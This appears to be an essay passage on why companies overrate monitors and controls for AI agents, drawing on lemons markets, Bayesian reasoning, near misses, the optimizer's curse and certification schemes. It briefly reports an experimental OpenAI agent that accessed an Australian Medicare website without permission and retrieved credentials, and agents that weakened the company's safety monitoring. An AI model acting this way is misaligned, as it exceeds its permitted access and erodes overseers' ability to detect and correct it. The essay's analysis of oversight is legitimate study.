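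The market for agents' skills looks most like Akerlof's. Agents can now hire other agents through shared protocols, which let an agent list what it can do but not how often it gets it right. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, imagines an agent that is reviewing a contract and hires another to summarise the clauses on who compensates whom for losses. The second agent runs on a cheaper model that mixes up the parties. It returns a fluent but incorrect summary with no error message, and the first agent puts it into the final document. Such mistakes also accumulate. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

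Mittal then proves that such a market fails under certain assumptions. Some providers are reliable and others aren't, and advertising costs nothing, so an unreliable provider can copy whatever a reliable one claims. Customers can't tell them apart, so they trust all of them equally. Providers therefore earn nothing extra by paying to become more reliable, and none do. This changes if making a false claim costs more than it gains, for example because customers test providers with tasks whose answers they already know.

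In Mittal's simulation, half of the providers began by investing in reliability. Reliable providers were right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. When advertising was free, almost none were still investing after a few rounds. When false claims cost one and a half times what they gained, 58% of providers went on investing. Mittal chose the simulation's inputs to illustrate the proofs, so they are not estimates of how reliable real agents are.

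The proofs also assume that providers know how reliable they are, but Mittal describes the typical false claim as sincere, because language models are poor judges of their own competence. That situation is closer to a market for silver bullets. A penalty deters a provider from making a false claim only if the provider at least suspects the claim is false. Test tasks are more robust, because the customer can learn something about the agent from them whatever its provider believes.

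### An experiment with lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose in a market like this. They had 330 people each make 30 decisions about whether skin images showed signs of cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for correct answers and found out after each decision whether it was correct.

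Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Earlier studies led the researchers to expect that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers kept this number constant but didn't announce it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw each system's accuracy in earlier tests, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which gave the remaining lemons away. The table shows how often a delegated decision would be right if people made the best use of what they saw:

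| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 90% |

Delegating is worthwhile if the figure is above 55%. A typical participant should have delegated with three lemons regardless of what she could see, with six only if she could see the accuracy scores, and with nine only if she could see everything.

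Participants delegated less as the number of lemons rose, but they adjusted much too little. The groups that saw only names and those that saw accuracy together delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They used the systems too little when most were good and too much when most were bad.

The accuracy scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated. The scores cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon by about 90% when there were three lemons, 60% when there were six and 55% when there were nine. Participants got about 1.2 more answers right per ten with three lemons and 0.8 more with six, but the scores did not clearly improve their results with nine.

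Even the people who saw everything delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They almost always avoided the lemons when they delegated, but on average they missed about five correct answers out of 30 by not delegating more. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

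The experiment also tested only half of Akerlof's theory. The sellers were simulated and the price was fixed, so good systems couldn't leave the market. Participants adjusted slowly even though they learned whether each decision was right. An overseer rarely learns whether her monitor was right to let an action through, so she is likely to adjust even more slowly.

### Why firms might check their agents too little

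Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that companies will spend too little on verifying what their agents do. A company that checks its agents produces tools and knowledge that help others, but it pays the whole cost itself. It may also bear only part of the harm when its agents go wrong. In a slightly simplified form of their notation, the company chooses its checking effort v so that

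κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L × ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more checking. On the right, ϑ is the share of the harm that the company bears, L is how much work its agents do, and 1 − τ is how far that work departs from what people intended. The last term is how much the verifiable share of agents' work grows when companies as a whole put in more effort. For society, ϑ is 1, because all of the harm falls on someone. For a company it is usually lower, so the company checks less than would be best for everyone. If the cost of checking rises with the square of the effort and the other terms stay fixed, a company that bears a fifth of the harm will do a fifth of the checking that would be best for everyone.

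Catalini and colleagues say this underinvestment creates "a lemons market for agentic labor", in which cheap, unchecked work crowds out careful work. They don't derive this from the equation, which describes companies that leave others to bear some of the harm. A company can do that without deceiving its customers, so the equation would hold even if every customer could see how much checking each company did.

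Catalini and colleagues also warn that companies will use AI to check AI. This makes checking cheaper, so more work counts as verified. But a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will pass the agent's mistakes, and confidence will rise while the work gets worse. This is the closest these models come to predicting overrating, but it follows from their assumption that shared errors have a large effect, and they do not measure how large it is.

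### Buyers who ought to be suspicious

Akerlof's buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, but they know this, so they end up paying $1,000 for cars worth $1,000. An overseer who reasoned the same way would assume that an unfamiliar monitor was mediocre, pay little for it and keep the agent away from valuable systems. The theory predicts distrust, so it can't by itself explain the confidence overseers expressed in surveys.

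The other theories don't require overrating either. In Mittal's proofs, customers trust every provider only as much as the average provider deserves, though the agent in the contract example accepts a stranger's work without question. The companies Grigg describes buy security products to avoid blame, which they can do without believing that the products work. Those that Catalini and colleagues describe may know that nobody is checking their agents. So a company that buys a weak monitor and gives its agent access to everything doesn't necessarily overrate the monitor.

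Erlei and colleagues found something like overrating when they asked participants how many of the ten systems were lemons. When six or nine were lemons, participants guessed too few, and their guesses improved little over the experiment. But when three were lemons, they guessed too many. People who are unsure often give answers near the middle of a scale, which alone could produce this pattern.

If the buyers in Anderson and Moore's town believed whatever the sellers told them, they would pay $2,000 for any car, and all 100 would sell, including 50 lemons at twice their value. Good cars would stay on the market, but a company that makes monitors would have little reason to build a good one if a cheap one sold for the same price. Trusting and suspicious buyers can therefore both end up with poor safeguards, though the trusting ones pay high prices and feel protected. Both groups lack the same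 information, so that lack can't explain why only one of them is trusting.

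## Why does missing information produce confidence rather than doubt?

A buyer who knows that she knows nothing about a monitor should assume it is mediocre. She will overrate it only if she draws a wrong conclusion from the little she sees or believes someone who gains by reassuring her. Researchers have described several ways this can happen, mostly outside AI. For AI agents, the evidence is often only that overseers are in situations where people make these mistakes.

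### Years without an incident

An overseer who has never measured how well a control works still knows whether anything has gone wrong. How much she can learn from a year without incidents depends on how many harmful actions the agent attempted, which she usually doesn't know.

Suppose a control is either strong, stopping 90% of harmful attempts, or weak, stopping 10%, and the overseer thinks both equally likely. Attempts happen independently, with an average of λ a year, and an incident occurs when one gets past the control. The chance of a year without an incident is e^(−0.1λ) if the control is strong and e^(−0.9λ) if it is weak. By Bayes' rule, a year without an incident multiplies the odds that the control is strong by the ratio of these chances, e^(0.8λ).

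| Expected attempts in the year | Chance of a quiet year, strong control | Chance of a quiet year, weak control | Belief that the control is strong after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 91% | 52% |
| 1 | 90% | 41% | 69% |
| 5 | 61% | 1% | 98% |

If there is one attempt every ten years, nearly every year is quiet whichever control she has, so a quiet year should raise her belief that her control is strong only from 50% to 52%. If there are five attempts a year, a weak control would almost certainly have let something through, so after one quiet year she can be 98% sure that hers is strong. At the lower rate she would need 50 quiet years to be as sure, and her agent and her control would both have changed long before then.

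Overseers overrate a control if they assume many attempts when there were few. Someone who assumes five a year when the true rate is 0.1 will expect her control to stop 89% of future attempts, though the evidence supports an estimate of only about half. If she instead thinks the two rates equally likely, a quiet year should raise her belief in the strong control to 63% and her belief that attempts are rare to 76%, so she learns more about how often the agent makes attempts than about how well the control works.

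Logs can lead an overseer to overestimate how often her agent attempts serious harm. If a monitor blocks something in one of every ten sessions, as Gusto's did, and she counts every denial as such an attempt, she will think the attempts are constant and see a year without an incident as strong evidence that the monitor works. But if most of the denied commands were harmless, that year is very weak evidence.

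It is unclear how often overseers reason this way, because the surveys measured their confidence and incidents but not how many attempts they assumed. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a similar process, "calibration debt", in which people rely on an AI system more and more as it keeps working, while severe failures are too rare to correct them. This is plausible, but the paper is a perspective piece, and its graph of this process is a sketch that isn't based on data. The closest experimental support comes from Erlei's study, where participants delegated too often when most systems were low-quality, even though they learned the result of every decision.

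### Harm that nobody notices

The calculation above assumes that the overseer hears about every incident. Suppose instead that a company's board hears only about the harmful actions its monitor catches. The agents in each of two companies take 100 harmful actions, and the first company's monitor catches 80 of them while the second's catches 5. The second company looks much safer, although its monitor missed 95 harmful actions and the first company's missed only 20.

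The overseer could get a fair estimate of the total by dividing the number of reports by the detection rate, but she doesn't know that rate. Five reports could mean about five harmful actions or about a hundred. Unnoticed harm also makes quiet years less informative. If she notices only a tenth of the incidents that get past her control, a quiet year with five expected attempts raises her belief in the strong control to 60% instead of 98%.

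In 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission, and nobody noticed for weeks. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent had difficulty finding the figures and got into the site, a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

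Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The agency's staff found the email the next day, 12 weeks after the breach. An official who in July took the lack of reports as a sign that the website was secure would have been wrong.

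OpenAI found the breach because it had begun reviewing old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face. But even a deliberate search can miss things. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Gibson reports that by the end of September, OpenAI was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It still had no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

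The case is good evidence that silence can last for months after a real breach. It provides little evidence about the controls on OpenAI's public products, because the experimental model lacked some of their safeguards. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's staff had overrated their monitoring, since the published accounts don't include what staff believed about it in June. The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, and at one of them the material appears to have been public already. A company that searches harder will find minor cases as well as serious ones, and both will make its record look worse.

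The agent can also affect what the overseer learns. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

### Near misses that look like successes

Sometimes an overseer sees that something nearly went wrong and still becomes more confident. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. When they asked students and NASA staff to rate project managers, participants rated those who had been lucky much like those whose projects had simply succeeded. They also found that information about near misses encouraged people to take more risk later. Their explanation is that people count a near miss as a success, so they feel safer although the statistical risk hasn't changed.

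Suppose a coding agent issues a command to delete a production database. No control stops it, but the command fails because the connection drops. If the connection would drop for only one such command in five, the company should expect about four completed deletions for every failure. But the monthly report will show no data lost, and a manager may even describe the episode as proof that the system is robust.

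Surviving a danger can be evidence of safety. If a monitor blocks a deletion, and would reliably block it again, the overseer has good reason to trust the monitor a little more. To tell whether she has such evidence, she has to find out why the harm didn't occur. Some of the organisations in Enterprise Management Associates' survey that caught an agent's action in time probably had good controls, while others were probably just lucky.

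Perhaps the reviewers in Dissanayake's experiment paid closer attention for a task or so after a visible failure, but a near miss that looks like a success may not have even that effect. People seem to take more care when they think of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, rather than one that the system withstood. Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied how NASA recognised near misses. Design World reports that recognition rose when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of a project. Companies often adopt agents to work faster, so their leaders may well be emphasising efficiency over safety.

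This mechanism has better experimental support than the idea that overseers assume too many attempts, because Dillon and Tinsley observed the mistake directly and some of their participants worked for a space agency, which handles serious risks. The experiments didn't involve AI agents, though. A software team may also see far more near misses than a space agency, which could teach it to recognise them or lead it to ignore them.

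### The best-looking control

An overseer can also overrate a control because of how she chose it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average.

Suppose five controls are each worth 50 points on some scale. A test of each control has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, and none of the tests favours any vendor. The highest of the five scores will still average about 62, because the winner usually has the luckiest error. The overseer buys the winning control and believes it's worth about 62.

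The winner's curse gets worse as the tests get less accurate. With an error of 2 points, the winner would score about 52, and with an error of 20 it would score about 73. This is the most direct reason missing information might produce confidence. A less informative test leads her to a higher estimate of the control she buys, but only if she takes the winning score at face value.

Real controls differ in quality, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a faulty simulation that had made the curse look too mild. When the three options in their example are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the buyer picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still too high by 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. When they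 are two standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what the buyer knew beforehand. In the simplest case, where test errors and true values both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

adjusted score = m + (score − m) × V/(V + E)

Here m is the average quality of such controls, V is the variance of their true quality, and E is the variance of the test's error. If controls average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 10, then V is 5², or 25, and E is 10², or 100. The buyer should move only a fifth of the way from the average to the score, so the best estimate of true quality for a winning score of 62 is about 52.

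The winner's curse applies to AI safeguards too, but the size of its effect depends on how companies choose them. An overseer who uses whichever monitor came with her agent hasn't chosen it for its test score. The vendor may have, if it tested many versions, released the best and published that version's score. Testing the released version again would give an estimate without the curse. Many companies probably choose on price, convenience or reputation, in which case the curse would affect their estimates of those qualities more than their estimates of protection.

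### What vendors leave out

The optimizer's curse can occur even when nobody hides anything, but vendors also choose which results to publish. Economic theory suggests that an overseer should therefore treat a missing detection rate on a product page as bad news rather than as neutral.

Suppose five vendors sell monitors that catch 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of harmful actions. Each vendor knows its own rate and could prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50%, so the vendors at 70% and 90% gain by publishing their rates. The average of the remaining three is 30%, so the vendor at 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, and the vendor at 30% publishes. Only the worst vendor has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer that a silent vendor's monitor catches 10%.

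This argument works only if buyers draw the right conclusion at each step. If they keep assuming that a silent vendor is average, the vendors at 10% and 30% can stay quiet. Buyers will credit each with 50%, although the two average 20%, and so will overrate both monitors without anyone having told them anything false.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this reasoning in a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender disclosed nothing. Senders who withheld more tended to expect more trust from receivers, and senders' expectations were accurate on average.

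The researchers add that receivers were not sceptical enough "in the absence of repeated feedback". Overseers of AI agents get very little feedback about protection, so they resemble those receivers. The receivers also acted in line with their stated beliefs, so they seem to have misjudged the silence rather than merely chosen carelessly. However, a company's security team may be more suspicious than the participants in an experiment, and it can ask a vendor for the missing figure.

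A more serious difficulty is that a vendor may not know its monitor's detection rate, as in Grigg's market for silver bullets. A vendor with a good monitor may be silent only because nobody has run the test, and a vendor with a poor one can claim the same reason. Buyers should still lower their estimate of a silent vendor's monitor somewhat, because a vendor that expects a good result has more reason to run the test, but they can't conclude that every silent vendor has the worst monitor.

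### People with reasons to reassure

The person who describes a control to a company's board is often the person who chose it. Suppose she doubts the weak monitor in the earlier production-database example, which leaves a 4.5% chance of losing the database in a given year. If she admits her doubts, the project will be delayed and she will lose a $20,000 bonus. If she says the monitor is excellent, there is a 95.5% chance that no incident will contradict her that year. Over one year, she comes out ahead financially by reassuring the board unless an incident would cost her at least $440,000 more than if she had warned them.

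She doesn't overrate the monitor herself, but her board will if it believes her statement. A sensible board would discount what she says, just as a sensible buyer would discount a vendor's silence. Boards make the problem worse when they judge managers by results. Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's study largely did this, giving lucky managers much the same ratings as successful ones. If two managers both have a quiet year, the one who accepted a weak control may look more efficient than the one who paid for a better one.

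For AI agents, the argument depends mostly on these incentives. The vendors' surveys can't show whether executives believed what they said, because an executive who answers questions about her own company may also be trying to reassure others. To tell the difference, a researcher could ask executives to bet on their controls, or compare their private estimates with what they tell the board. If the private estimates were much lower, companies would need to change what they reward, because better information about the monitor wouldn't help a manager who already knows it's weak.

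### Why mistakes about security last

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that some mistaken beliefs about security can survive any amount of experience. A single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no number of years without one can show that it is secure, because a break-in could still happen tomorrow.

Two kinds of claim about a control X then behave very differently:

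- **X is sufficient.** Every system with X is in Y. One successful attack on a system with X refutes this claim, but no observation can prove it.
- **X is necessary.** Every system in Y has X. To refute this claim, someone would have to find a system that is in Y and lacks X. Since nobody can observe that a system is in Y, no observation can refute it.

Herley gives the example of a six-letter, all-lowercase password that he used at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that a secure password must be longer, because someone might guess the password next week.

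As a result, no observation can prove a control unnecessary, though companies can always find a reason to add one. Herley points out that the usual advice to choose a different strong password for every account would require someone with 100 accounts to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. Each rule may be sufficient against some attack, but people who treat all the rules as necessary can end up demanding the impossible.

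A more modest claim, that a control improves security, can be just as hard to refute. Suppose a company removes approval prompts from half its teams and the number of incidents stays the same. A defender of the prompts can reply that they are a backup that matters only when other controls fail, that attackers haven't yet noticed the change, or that incidents are too rare for a difference to show. Each of these replies is sometimes right. Herley calculates that if an attack affects one user in a million each year, a company would probably need to observe millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure works. But if no result could count against the prompts, the company will never learn whether it needs them.

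None of this proves that people overrate their controls. An overseer who accepted Herley's argument would trust a clean record less. The argument also applies to pessimistic claims. In the 2017 interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley says that if he calls a system insecure, nobody can ever prove him wrong. The argument explains how a company could keep believing for decades that a useless control is essential, but not why it came to believe so.

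Herley's proof also does not rule out measuring protection. It concerns whether a system will avoid bad outcomes forever, whereas a company can estimate how much protection a control gives over a particular period. And the proof assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. The Medicare breach went unrecognised for weeks. One failure should refute a claim that a control is sufficient, but people can go on believing even that claim if nobody has noticed the failure.

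Herley recommends that anyone who claims a control works state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and the results are no better with the control than without it, the claim is false. The conditions have to be precise, and Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of one so vague that nobody could show it had been met. Herley and van Oorschot add in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that having to say what would refute a claim forces people to clarify vague wording and hidden assumptions.

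"Our monitor keeps production data safe" doesn't specify what would show it to be false. A better claim would be that, over the next three months, the monitor will stop at least 90% of the agent's commands that would delete production data, and that most of those commands would run if there were no monitor. The company could find out if this claim was false, but it would still need to estimate how often its agent issues such commands to determine how much harm the monitor prevents.

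## When does a certificate or safety claim carry information?

An overseer who can't test a monitor can still look at what its vendor has done to win her trust. Vendors of AI agents buy certificates, publish test results and make promises about safety. Economists call such an act a signal if others can see it, it takes money or effort, and it tells them about quality they can't see. The act tells them about quality only if it is harder for a vendor with a poor product than for a vendor with a good one.

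### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If less able students find the degree too hard to be worth the effort, graduates will be the more able applicants, even if the course taught them nothing useful. A signal works like this only if getting it is worthwhile for good performers but not for poor ones.

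Suppose some vendors sell good monitors and others sell poor ones. A vendor gains $100,000 if buyers believe its monitor is good rather than poor. A certificate costs a good vendor $40,000 but would cost a poor one $120,000, because the poor one would fail the audit several times before passing. A good vendor therefore comes out $60,000 ahead and a poor one would lose $20,000, so only good vendors buy the certificate. Economists call this a separating outcome.

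Then somebody starts selling templates that let any vendor pass at a cost of 10. All 100 vendors buy the certificate (this is called pooling), so a certified vendor has a 30% chance of being good, which is what a buyer would have assumed without the certificate. Sensible buyers now give certified vendors credit worth only 30, but vendors keep paying because 30 is more than 10 and a vendor without a certificate would look poor. Buyers who haven't noticed the change still treat every certified monitor as good, so they overrate 70 of the 100.

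There are cases in between. The table assumes that buyers know what share of certified vendors are good:

| Cost to a good vendor | Cost to a poor vendor | Who buys the certificate | Share of certified vendors that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 30 good | 100% |
| 10 | 120 | 30 good | 100% |
| 10 | 60 | 30 good, 20 poor | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 good, 70 poor | 30% |

The second row shows that a cheap certificate can still be a good one. Software that cuts a good vendor's paperwork does no harm if poor vendors still fail. In the third row, a certificate that only good vendors held would be worth 100, so poor vendors would pay 60 for it. If they all bought it, it would be worth only 30. They stop buying once 20 of them have it, because it is then worth exactly 60.

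A high price alone doesn't make a certificate informative. A fee of 80 for everyone costs companies with poor monitors no more than companies with good ones, and it may simply keep out small companies.

Spence's condition is about sorting vendors, but a certificate can also improve them. If every vendor has to repair something to pass an audit, buyers are better off even when all of them pass, though they can't use the certificate to choose between vendors.

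### Seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine for a privacy seal to show on their pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seals told visitors anything. He used a form of the condition that doesn't require knowing anybody's costs. A seal should make a visitor more trusting only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

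P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

To find out which sites were trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's robots visited websites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form, and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. For roughly half a million of the most visited sites, Edelman compared these findings with whether the site held a seal.

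TRUSTe's seal failed the test. Of its 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. In the formula's terms, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have become slightly more suspicious on seeing the seal.

TRUSTe's customers' sites may have failed more often because they were more complicated, which gave them more ways to fail automated tests. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

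On its blog, TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants never earned certification, that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four bad sites that carried TRUSTe's seal. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, a third was listed only because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new kind of certification. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that one of the departed sites had held its certificate for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight, though their practices "were bad all along".

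TRUSTe and Edelman were partly measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules covered what a site disclosed about personal data, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. But Edelman is right that visitors seemed to read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and TRUSTe's marketing quoted a customer who said the seal had "built confidence" with site visitors. TRUSTe's point about mandatory changes is evidence that its process improved sites, but not that the seal separated trustworthy sites from untrustworthy ones, because a site that sends spam can rewrite its privacy policy about as easily as one that doesn't.

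BBBOnLine did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for other sites. With numbers that small, the difference could be chance, but it fits Spence's condition. The two organisations charged similar top fees ($7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine), but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine required membership of the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. A site that cheats its customers can't easily produce that record. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, though. It issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

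Edelman suggests that some visitors kept trusting TRUSTe's seal because they learn slowly and judge it by its earlier holders. Otherwise, visitors should eventually have learned to ignore the seal, and then no site would have paid for it. Companies with good reputations had founded TRUSTe, and sites such as Microsoft's and eBay's displayed its seal, so less reputable sites could benefit from those companies' reputations by displaying it too. The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. Slow learning would produce this trend, though the trend is less certain because Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour. An overseer who trusts a certificate because the first few vendors to earn it were good could make the same mistake.

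### A shop built to fail

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require shops that take card payments to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. Most online shops show that they meet it by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly scan, in which a security company's software examines the site from outside. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, investigated how insecure a shop could be and still pass.

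They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and ordered scans from six companies. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside. After each scan, they fixed only the flaws the company required them to fix, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed. All six companies certified it with serious flaws still in place.

| Scanner's price per year | On the official list of approved scanners? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
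|---|---|---|---|
| $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

Price was a poor guide to how strict a scanner was. The most expensive scanner gave the same results as one that cost a sixth as much, because the cheaper company used the more expensive company's system. Both left more flaws in place than the $250 scanner.

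All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The official guidelines called for automatic failure in this case, but four of the companies passed the shop even though the problem hadn't been fixed. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict company may lose customers who are tired of failing.

A shop with good security could pass any of these scans cheaply, but one with poor security would do best to pick the most lenient scanning company. That company required only three repairs, but it wasn't on the approved list. The most lenient approved company required ten. So a customer who knows only that a shop is certified has to assume it may have used the most lenient company its bank accepts. If she knew it had used the strictest one, she would know that most of the detectable flaws were gone.

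The questionnaire is even easier for a shop with poor security to fake. In the longest version, 271 of the 340 questions concern company policies and the capabilities of the shop's software, and no outside scanner can verify the answers. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, though card companies may fine a shop if breaking the rules leads to a breach.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 less intrusive checks on 1,203 real shops. 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more. This is weaker evidence about certificates than the experiment, because the researchers assumed, without confirming it, that the shops had the certification banks require. The most common flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on code loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker would need to do further work to exploit. But it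 is hard to excuse the 14% of shops that didn't make sure sensitive information travelled over an encrypted connection.

The experiment didn't cover the on-site audits that the largest merchants need, and six scanners is a small sample. The experiment's main strength is that the researchers knew what was wrong with the shop. Nobody can tell from a list of customers who passed how strict a certifier is, because all of them might deserve to pass.

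### Nearly identical audit reports

Software companies, including many that sell AI agents, often show customers a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant writes the report under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and gives an opinion on how the company protects its customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

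Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sold software that automates much of the preparation for compliance audits. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous critic who claimed to be a former client, accused the company of fraud. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that it produced fake evidence and sent clients to auditors who approved whatever they received, "creating the appearance of compliance without the underlying substance". The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights reports the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to their grammatical errors. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had submitted any evidence.

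Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based partly on fabricated claims in a video on 3 April. By then Delve's accelerator, Y Combinator, had removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post from a company that sells whistleblowing software, says that a class action naming Delve reached a federal court in California later that month.

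Honest auditors can produce reports with similar wording, because they reuse standard language and because companies that rent servers from the same provider will have many of the same controls. The parts that depend on the client should differ, such as its risks, the records the auditor sampled and the results. In May 2026, the AICPA sent an alert about SOC 2 audits to the accountants who review other accountants' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures do not meet professional standards.

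Delve and its critics disagree about what work Delve removed. By Delve's account, it cut the paperwork and left the judgement to auditors, so a company with poor security could still fail. If DeepDelver is right, Delve also removed the part of the work that a company with poor security would have struggled with, and customers could learn almost nothing from the reports. A customer with a single report couldn't have known which account was right, because each report might look normal by itself. The pattern showed up only when somebody compared hundreds of them.

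Companies with good security lose too if a certificate becomes this easy to get, because it no longer sets them apart. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Lovable, the AI software platform with the AIUC-1 certificate, among the Delve clients that announced they were moving to other suppliers. The allegations concern SOC 2 reports, not the AIUC-1 certificate.

### What would a poor agent vendor find hard to copy?

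**ISO 42001** is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the company has policies, makes people responsible for them, assesses its risks and follows its own procedures. A company whose monitor misses most harmful commands can do all of this. A disorganised company would find it harder, especially if the auditor asks for records of problems it found and fixed over several years. The certificate therefore mainly signals good organisation. Well-organised companies probably build better monitors on average, but a buyer can't work out a monitor's detection rate from the certificate. Some companies will also buy the certificate for legal cover, whatever it signals.

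**AIUC-1**, the standard for AI agents that Lovable and Cursor went to auditors for, looks more promising because it includes repeated technical tests. A poor vendor can copy another company's policies, but its agent still has to behave well when someone else tests it. How much this tells a buyer depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose 30% of agents are good, a good agent passes a round of tests 95% of the time, and a poor one passes 50% of the time:

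| Rule for holding the certificate | Good agents that qualify | Poor agents that qualify | Chance that a certified agent is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the only attempt | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| Pass any one of three attempts | Nearly 100% | 87.5% | 33% |
| Pass four quarterly rounds in a row | 81% | 6% | 85% |

The certificate carries almost no information if applicants can retry in private, even though the tests are the same. Requiring them to pass four rounds in a row makes it quite informative, but also turns away about a fifth of the good agents. A buyer should therefore ask a certifier how many applicants failed, how often they could try again, and whether a later failure becomes public.

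The last row assumes that each round is a fresh test. If the questions stay the same, a vendor can adjust its agent to them, and a poor agent that passes once will keep passing. The council that runs the payment-card standard told Rahaman and colleagues that it constantly updates its tests to stop the scanners it approves from gaming them.

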